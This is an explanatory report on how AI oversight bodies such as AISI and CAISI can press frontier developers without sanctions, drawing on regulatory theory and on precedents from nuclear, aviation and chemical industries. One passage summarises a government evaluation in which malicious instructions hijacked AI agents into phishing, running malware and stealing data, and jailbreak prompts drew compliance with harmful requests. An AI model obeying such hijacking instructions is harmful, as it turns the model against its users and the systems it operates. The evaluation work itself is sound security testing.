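# Informal levers for AI oversight bodies that cannot impose sanctions

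## The enforcement pyramid and AI bodies that lack its upper levels

Governments oversee most dangerous industries through agencies that can punish. A food inspector can close a kitchen and an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, which is partly why firms cooperate with them. But the bodies that test the most advanced artificial intelligence in Britain and the US, the AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot impose sanctions. A sanction is a penalty under a body's own legal powers, such as a fine, an order or the loss of a licence. Both bodies test the models of frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose systems. They depend on pre-release access, a developer's permission to test a model before launch, and the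 developer is free to ignore their findings. The European Union's AI Office has more legal authority, but it also works largely through a voluntary code.

AI oversight bodies that cannot impose sanctions can still put pressure on companies. A critical report may embarrass a company, a ministry may buy from a competitor, and ministers may threaten a new law. These are informal levers, meaning ways to press a firm to cooperate other than sanctions the body can impose itself. Scholars of regulation have long asked how effective such levers are, and the best-known theory on the subject is, at first sight, discouraging.

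### From persuasion to the loss of a licence

The enforcement pyramid comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist who had spent years watching inspectors deal with coal mines and nursing homes. People in their field disagreed about whether businesses obey only under threat of punishment or respond better to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that the regulator try persuasion first and turn to harsher penalties only if the firm keeps refusing. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

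Ayres and Braithwaite's example pyramid has six levels. Suppose a nursing home keeps too few staff at night. The inspector starts with persuasion, explaining the danger to residents and discussing how the home might fix it. If nothing changes, the agency sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil penalty, which is a fine that requires no criminal conviction, and then a criminal prosecution. If the home still does not comply, the agency suspends its licence, closing it temporarily, and finally revokes the licence for good. The width of each level represents its share of enforcement activity, so the pyramid is broad at the base and narrow at the tip. Other industries need different levels, and Ayres and Braithwaite note that this set would not suit banking.

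A regulator moves up and down the pyramid by following tit-for-tat, a rule from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, the firm gains by evading the rules and the regulator gains by punishing, whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator begins leniently, punishes once the firm evades, and becomes lenient again once the firm complies, so a firm profits only briefly from cheating and benefits from reforming. The rule works only if the two sides expect to meet again. Persuasion fails against a one-off customs offender from abroad, because a purely profit-seeking firm will always cheat in a single encounter. An AI oversight body does at least meet frontier developers repeatedly, because they release one model after another.

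The severe penalty at the top of the pyramid has most of its effect without anyone using it. On this account, a firm heeds an inspector's advice because it knows that refusal can lead to harsher measures. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that both persuasion and self-regulation are less likely to work without the upper levels. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, restated the claim that the tougher the peak, the more disputes the parties settle at the cooperative base. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, made the same point about tax authorities, which seldom need coercion if taxpayers regard them as legitimate and know that the coercive power exists.

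Drawing on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, Chester Bowles estimated that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. A threat is credible when the firm expects the regulator to carry it out and that would cost the firm more than complying.

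A threat is credible only if the agency could plausibly carry it out. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. No politician would tolerate that for an ordinary breach, so the station can safely ignore the threat. The middle levels of the pyramid are meant to solve this problem by giving the agency measures it could plausibly use soon. They also make stalling less attractive. Even a firm that would gain by complying may hold out if it expects to negotiate, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. Penalties that rise with each refusal remove that gain. The same problem arises in AI, where a government's strongest measure against a developer, forcing a model off the market, is as drastic as closing a television station.

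The evidence for the theory was thinner in 1992 than its later fame might suggest. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group they called "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig, but these agencies hardly ever used such powers and mostly relied on quiet persuasion. The data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, cites more recent support, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime.

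Braithwaite's own fieldwork also contains cases that fit the theory badly. Nursing homes in places where the inspectorate never prosecuted anyone still quite often agreed to expensive changes. Managers explained that it was the law, or that they agreed with the inspector about what was best for residents. So persuasion can work without the pyramid's upper levels. But a body that asks for something no law requires can appeal only to the second reason.

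Some weak agencies bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions ended in trivial fines, talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and presented the process as unstoppable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country, since one determined firm could expose it. An agency can also undermine its bluff by admitting its weakness, as the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal may have done in 1987 when its chairman called it a toothless tiger. AISI and CAISI have little room to bluff because their lack of power is public knowledge and the companies they deal with can afford good lawyers.

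### What AISI, CAISI and the AI Office may do

In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) urges AI regulators to consider their full range of tools, from collaboration to adversarial enforcement. AISI and CAISI have only the collaborative tools.

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. It tests leading models before release, works with developers on safety and security, informs officials in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research. It has no direct regulatory powers, so it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or hold back a launch. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the House of Commons whether the voluntary approach needed review. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images.

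AISI does have money, technical staff and the attention of ministers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (mid-2026) puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. CAISI has about $15 million a year, which implies a little under $90 million for AISI. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, promised AISI an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*). AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

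At the end of November AISI published a letter from its directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The same day, Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. AISI can give a prime minister such a warning, but it cannot order a company to act on it.

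AISI's place in government is not entirely settled either. In July 2026 the new Burnham government decided to disband its parent department and move AISI's work into a larger one. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, sought reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum. He expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models.

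CAISI is weaker on nearly every count. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. It tests American models under voluntary agreements and also evaluates foreign ones. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Congress had still not written CAISI's responsibilities into law by mid-2026. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

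A White House can easily push aside an office that has no statute of its own. In April 2026, White House officials removed CAISI's newly chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports.

CAISI's $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that even a limited version of the center needs $26 million a year. The administration has asked for about that much, requesting an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing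 that CAISI could benefit from more resources. A bill before the House would authorise $20 million and give the center a basis in law. The legal basis would protect it from abolition by a hostile administration and the money would pay for more tests, but developers could still disregard the results.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet the Act's duties, but the duties themselves are mandatory, and the Commission can demand information and impose fines. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office is backed by anything like the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid.

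*When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* revises the theory in a way that fits the British and American position rather well. It proposes a "regulatory diamond" that joins ordinary compliance with the law to what Kolieb calls aspirational regulation. Almost everything AISI and CAISI ask of a developer is aspirational in this sense, since a company that refuses has usually broken no enforceable rule.

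### Borrowed levers

Braithwaite met a similar problem in poor countries, where the state struggles to escalate against powerful corporations. The response there was a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a weak regulator gathers strength by bringing in other actors. An AI body without sanctions can try five levers, and most of them need someone else's help:

- Publicity: the body publishes what it found, or reveals that a developer refused a test, and the developer's reputation suffers.
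- Purchasing: government departments make cooperation a condition of their contracts, or take their business elsewhere.
- Threatened legislation: ministers or legislators let it be known that they will impose binding rules if voluntary cooperation fails.
- Another agency's powers: a department that does hold legal authority, over exports for instance, uses it against the developer.
- A legal backstop: a binding duty, with penalties, applies to any developer that refuses or breaks the voluntary arrangement.

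The original theory covers threatened legislation. Ayres and Braithwaite drew one pyramid for single firms and another for whole industries. The industry pyramid starts with self-regulation and rises to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them. The next levels are direct government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. Only a government or legislature can move an industry up those levels, and a testing body can at most advise one to do so.

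Much of the dispute over these levers in 2026 concerned two Anthropic models. Claude Mythos, announced that April, has an advanced ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Fable is the version Anthropic fitted with safeguards for public use. The US government imposed export controls on both, and CAISI, the office with the technical expertise, played only a peripheral part in the decision.

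### When compliance pays

Whether a lever is credible depends on a comparison that any finance department could make. Let c be the cost to the developer of complying, p the chance that someone uses the lever if it refuses, and L the loss it would then suffer. A developer that cares only about money complies when

c < p × L

Suppose a pre-release test would cost a developer $20 million, mostly through delay, and the lever would cost it $500 million if used. If the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance the lever will be used, its expected loss from refusing is $50 million, so it complies. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $15 million, so it refuses. The break-even probability is 4 percent, which is c divided by L.

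These terms make the television regulator's difficulty clear. Threatening to ban the model outright would raise L tenfold to $5 billion, and a chance of only 0.4 percent would then be enough. But politicians are more reluctant to take harsher measures. If the chance falls to 0.2 percent, the expected loss is $10 million, and the bigger threat achieves less than the smaller one.

The expected losses from different levers also add up. Ayres and Braithwaite picture the firm facing a set of possible sanctions, each with its own severity and probability, and informal levers can be treated the same way. If the developer faces a 30 percent chance of a damaging report that costs it $20 million, a 5 percent chance of losing $200 million in government contracts, and a 1 percent chance of a law that costs it $1 billion, the expected losses are $6 million, $10 million and $10 million. Each is less than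 the $20 million cost of the test, but together they come to $26 million.

The value of p is the developer's own estimate, which is why Hawkins's inspectors could get results from weak penalties as long as firms believed in them. It also covers only the difference that refusal makes. If a legislature is 40 percent likely to pass a law whatever one company does, that law gives the company no reason to cooperate. This problem is especially serious for threats against a whole industry, because each firm bears the full cost of its own compliance while every firm benefits if a law is headed off. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a partial remedy in industry associations, which sometimes discipline members that free ride on the good behaviour of the rest.

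Cooperation also brings a developer benefits that offset its costs. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Some of this help is hard to buy. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argues that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. If the developer in the example values the findings at $8 million, its net cost falls to $12 million. At a 3 percent chance that the lever is used, it will now comply rather than refuse.

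A month's delay for testing hurts a developer more if a rival launches in the meantime than if the rival is waiting for the same test. Once most developers accept testing, a refusal also stands out more, so publicity can do more damage.

Developers' own views about danger also matter. A company that believes its model might help someone build a biological weapon has reason to want an outside check whatever the government threatens, while one that thinks such fears are exaggerated will see the check mainly as a delay. Executives also care about reputation. In research with Brent Fisse, Braithwaite interviewed executives of large companies that had been through public scandals. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives regarded their own and their company's reputation as priceless. Executives may therefore treat L as larger than the financial loss in the company's accounts.

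Threats also have a drawback that the inequality does not capture. Braithwaite found that managers who saw themselves as responsible people resented inspectors who treated them as suspects, and became less willing to do more than the minimum. Ayres and Braithwaite connect this with more than 50 psychological studies in which inducements that felt controlling left people less motivated once the inducements were removed. The experiments they describe mostly involved children and students, so they are weak evidence about large companies. If the effect holds even roughly for companies, threats are particularly risky for AISI and CAISI, because their access to models depends on goodwill that a threat could use up.

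## Accident investigators, nuclear peer inspectors and a chemical industry code

Other industries had safety bodies that could not impose sanctions long before anyone tested AI models. Three American examples are well documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of nuclear staff to inspect one another's plants, and Responsible Care is a safety code that the chemical industry's trade association wrote for its members. The NTSB and INPO have a reputation for getting results, while Responsible Care became a standard example of failed self-regulation.

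### The accident investigators and the duty to reply

The NTSB works out why an aircraft crashed or a train derailed and recommends how to prevent a repeat. It cannot fine an airline or ground a fleet. Those powers belong to regulators in the Department of Transportation, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A recommendation usually addresses one problem that an investigation uncovered and specifies how to correct it, according to *Aviation Recommendations*, a web page from PHMSA, the department's pipeline and hazardous materials regulator.

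The U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires the secretary of transportation to reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department agrees to do and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) cuts the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB marks as urgent. It also requires the department's agencies to send regular written updates on every open recommendation.

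Suppose the NTSB concludes that a battery fire brought down a cargo aircraft and recommends fireproof containers. If the FAA thinks the containers are too heavy, the Department of Transportation has to give that reason in a written reply, which the crew's families, journalists and members of Congress can read. The NTSB also grades the replies, and can mark a recommendation still awaiting action "Open Unacceptable Response".

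Congress has often added to these duties, which date from 1975. In 2003 it required the department to report on open recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railway crossings and commercial drivers' medical certificates, and to update those reports every two years until it took final action or declared that it would take none. That requirement lapsed after 2008. If a report was more than 30 days late, the NTSB had to notify two congressional committees. Since 2010 the department has also had to send Congress a yearly list of the airline recommendations it has refused or not yet carried out, with an explanation for each missed deadline.

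Congress needed such laws because a prompt reply did not always lead to prompt action. In 1996 the GAO, Congress's auditor, asked the FAA to give target dates even for recommendations it had already agreed with. The longest delay concerned positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. The NTSB called for automatic train control after a collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The duty to reply made officials explain themselves for decades, but Congress made the system compulsory only in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

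The NTSB also has more power than its lack of sanctions suggests. Its investigators have a legal right to examine and test the wreckage, whereas AISI and CAISI see a model only if the developer agrees. The secretary of transportation must reply to the NTSB's recommendations, and the secretary's department can turn a recommendation into a binding rule for every airline, so an airline that dislikes one has to consider what the FAA will do with it. Neither Britain nor the US has an equivalent of the FAA for frontier models.

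### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without legislation. According to a 2011 white paper by Stoneturn, they also hoped to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

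The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". The utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could ruin the business for everyone, hence the book's title. Rees worked without INPO's cooperation and got his documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that is therefore subject to freedom of information law.

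The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked at the time. About 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking.

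All this was expensive. INPO had about 400 staff, paid them as much as the industry did, and had a budget of $99 million in 2010. CAISI's budget is less than a sixth of that.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives (26 of them in 2011) in a private room and reveals every site's grade. Stoneturn calls this "management by embarrassment". About 40 percent of sites received a 1, a slightly larger share a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the sites that earned a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

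Poor grades also cost money. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own, which uses INPO's ratings to charge the better sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and according to the oil spill commission, NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. No utility has tried to leave. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, creates a second financial tie. The writer Jack Devanney argues that the Act made the plants each other's insurers, and calls it a suicide pact.

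### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous success was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The documents show that INPO struggled to get its way there until the NRC stepped in, although the oil spill commission treats the case as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power.

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's directors a twelve-page letter on the history of the problem. John Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC. INPO's inspectors had found declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The managers became defensive. After another inspection in October 1986, the grade improved only to 4.

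The NRC did no better with persuasion. It criticised the company's management in a report in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. On 24 March 1987, it received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It ordered the plant to shut down within a week, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Pate's letter identifies the informants as General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They had told the company's managers first, without result.

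The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the Peach Bottom shutdown, but Pate's chronology attributes it to reports of sleeping operators. The commission also describes a grade of 5 as triggering a shutdown, but the plant was still open more than a year after it received one.

INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed, because the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. The company submitted a recovery plan in August 1987 that dealt mainly with the plant and its operators. Pate told a committee of the company's directors that management had not fundamentally changed, and an advisory panel from other utilities agreed. The chief operating officer at first refused to show INPO the company's internal investigation, and agreed only after a long telephone call. The investigation's interviews included accounts of everyone in the control room being asleep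 at once, and of operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights.

Pate's letter called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. INPO also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the chairman of the NRC. This closely resembles the networked escalation that Braithwaite recommends to weak regulators, since each recipient could hurt the company in ways INPO could not. Austin resigned the following month, one of several top executives who eventually lost their jobs. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The plant stayed closed for two years.

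### How well peer inspection worked

Nuclear plants became safer after 1979. The oil spill commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it calls collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s, and gives INPO part of the credit. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every utility was a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

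INPO keeps its grades secret so that plant staff will talk openly to its inspectors. It fought the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in court over this for nine years and won in 1993. In 1985 the Sillin Report, a review commissioned by the utilities, recommended naming both the best plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn, this was the only one of the report's recommendations that the industry rejected. Stoneturn thinks INPO will never reach its full power without publication. INPO does share some findings with the regulator, the NRC. The two meet four times a year to discuss trends, and INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

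### Responsible Care and the missing penalty

The chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls found that Americans blamed the industry as a whole. Between 1980 and 1990 the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in the US in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

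The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A member had to commit to reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. In theory the association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

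King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of toxic emissions reported by factories, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These were mostly large companies, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

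Chemicals differ enormously in toxicity and large plants emit more than small ones, so comparing total pollution would have been misleading. King and Lenox therefore gave a chemical more weight if the law treats a smaller spill of it as an emergency. A pound of arsenic, which has a one-pound threshold, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

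Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which removed permanent differences between firms, membership had no significant effect. The second model is a weak test because its estimate depends only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

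They attribute the result to free riding, because the association's name protected careless companies as well as careful ones and outsiders could not easily tell them apart. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The study did not examine accidents or worker safety. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members made faster cuts after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace, so Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

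In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a Responsible Care vice president replied to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, every member of the association had to be certified by an independent auditor.

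Third-party certification, the obvious remedy for free riding, does not seem to have worked either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

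This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, without setting a limit on pollution. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watched people run a reactor. In AI, an audit that confirms only that a developer has a written safety policy would have the same weakness as the chemical certificates. Testing the model itself, as AISI and CAISI do, is much closer to INPO's approach.

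### How frontier developers compare

Frontier developers have a clear advantage over chemical companies because there are so few of them, and in a small group everyone notices who is not cooperating. INPO could fit its members' chief executives into one room, while the chemical association had about 180 member firms.

But nuclear utilities had little reason to fear one another. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's later work, note that government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant elsewhere without helping a rival take its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff examine an unreleased model. The oil spill commission had a similar worry about drilling companies, which have valuable technical secrets and might also face antitrust claims if they policed one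 another. Government testers largely avoid the problem of secrets because they do not sell models, so AISI is better placed in that respect than an industry body.

Developers also share much less of the cost of an accident. They have no common insurer, so a careless company does not raise anyone else's premiums. They do share a reputation, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. The chemical companies were in the same position, and King and Lenox point out that an association trying to protect a reputation can work on public opinion instead of the underlying danger. A developer might also gain from a rival's accident if worried customers switched to its model. Making developers contribute to a fund that pays for one another's accidents could create a stronger common interest, but it would take a law.

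Neither industry ever carried out its threat to expel a member. Chemical companies had little reason to believe the threat, since the executives who ran their association gained nothing obvious from expelling anyone. NEIL's threat was credible because its owners would have had to pay for a careless member's accident. AISI can similarly refuse to test an uncooperative developer's models, but this threat is weak. In the earlier example, the developer valued the test findings at $8 million and put the cost of testing at $20 million, so losing the tests would save it $12 million.

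INPO could report a dangerous plant to the NRC, which could close it within days. AISI and CAISI have no comparable agency to turn to. The AI Office comes closest, but only for the European market.

The duty to reply would be the easiest of these arrangements to copy. A short law could require a developer to answer each of AISI's findings in writing, with reasons for any refusal. This would cost very little, but it would be weaker than the NTSB's version because the answer would come from the company, not from a regulator that could impose the change on the whole industry. If a new generation of models arrives roughly every four months, as Tarassenko's estimate implies, a reply after 90 days would come when the model was close to being replaced, so the 30-day limit for urgent recommendations would fit better. The law could delay publication of security flaws until the developer had fixed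 them.

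## Publishing findings about AI developers

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report it had promised to publish with such launches. No British or American law required the report, and AISI had no power to delay the release, so Google's critics could use only publicity against the company.

### Google's late safety report

The missing document was a model card, which some developers call a system card. It describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers and what the tests found. Google had promised this kind of openness to the US government, and again in 2024 when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the assessment.

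On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. On 9 April Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had apparently broken its promises.

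Google published a six-page model card later that month. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate", and the company promised a longer technical report with the final version. At least one expert on AI governance found the card inadequate. On 28 April Google amended it to mention "third party external testers" but did not name them. According to a timeline kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, the technical reports that followed, up to June, did not name the testers either, or state whether governments were involved. AISI appears to have received the model only after its release.

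Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of violating the 2024 commitments in an open letter on 29 August. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. PauseAI organised the letter, and its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The signatories wanted Google to clarify its commitment but did not threaten legislation or any other consequence. By then, the model card had been public for four months.

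Publicity may have sped up Google's release of the model card in April, although the company had said all along that it would publish one. Critics most wanted to know who had tested the model and when, and they still did not find out. This fits the way any developer weighs bad publicity against the burden of doing what critics ask. Google had already run its tests, so writing them up took little work, and even mild embarrassment could outweigh that. Giving a government institute several weeks with the model before launch would have been a much greater burden.

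Google was more punctual with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card on launch day in November 2025. Its rivals' records were mixed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, but published one for GPT-5 on launch day that August. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a card until August. Bad press may have prompted Google's improvement. The EU AI Act may also have contributed, since its duties for general-purpose models, which include documentation, began to apply in August 2025.

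### CAISI names DeepSeek, then stops publishing

Journalists and campaigners had led the criticism of Google, but a government body published unflattering findings about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published at the end of September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to GovConExec, the American models did better on almost every measure, and the best of them solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

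The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and make it send phishing emails, run malware or steal data in a simulation. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures. Agents running one DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running the American models. In tests of jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

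These findings were mostly useful to businesses choosing a model, and the US government presented them that way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." A foreign buyer might reasonably discount a comparison from a department that promotes American business, although the tests were specific enough for others to repeat. CAISI also didn't risk losing access to DeepSeek's models by publishing, because it could download them without permission. An American developer that disliked a report, however, could refuse the next test.

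There is little sign that the report changed DeepSeek's conduct. CAISI noted that use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Since the report, the company has received a lower safety grade from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

CAISI's freedom to publish did not last long. In May 2026, Transformer reported, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. The following month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing any model assessments. No statute protects CAISI's right to publish. A developer that expects CAISI to stay silent can assume that a damaging report is very unlikely, however bad the findings are.

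Developers can still mention a government body's findings in their own documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the vulnerabilities that AISI found. But developers decide what to include, and the same documents list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. AISI depends less on such disclosures than CAISI does because it still publishes some of its tests.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute does not need a government's permission to publish. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, covers nine companies. The institute collects public information and asks the companies to complete a survey. Independent reviewers then grade each company on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The scores use the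 American grade-point scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
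| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

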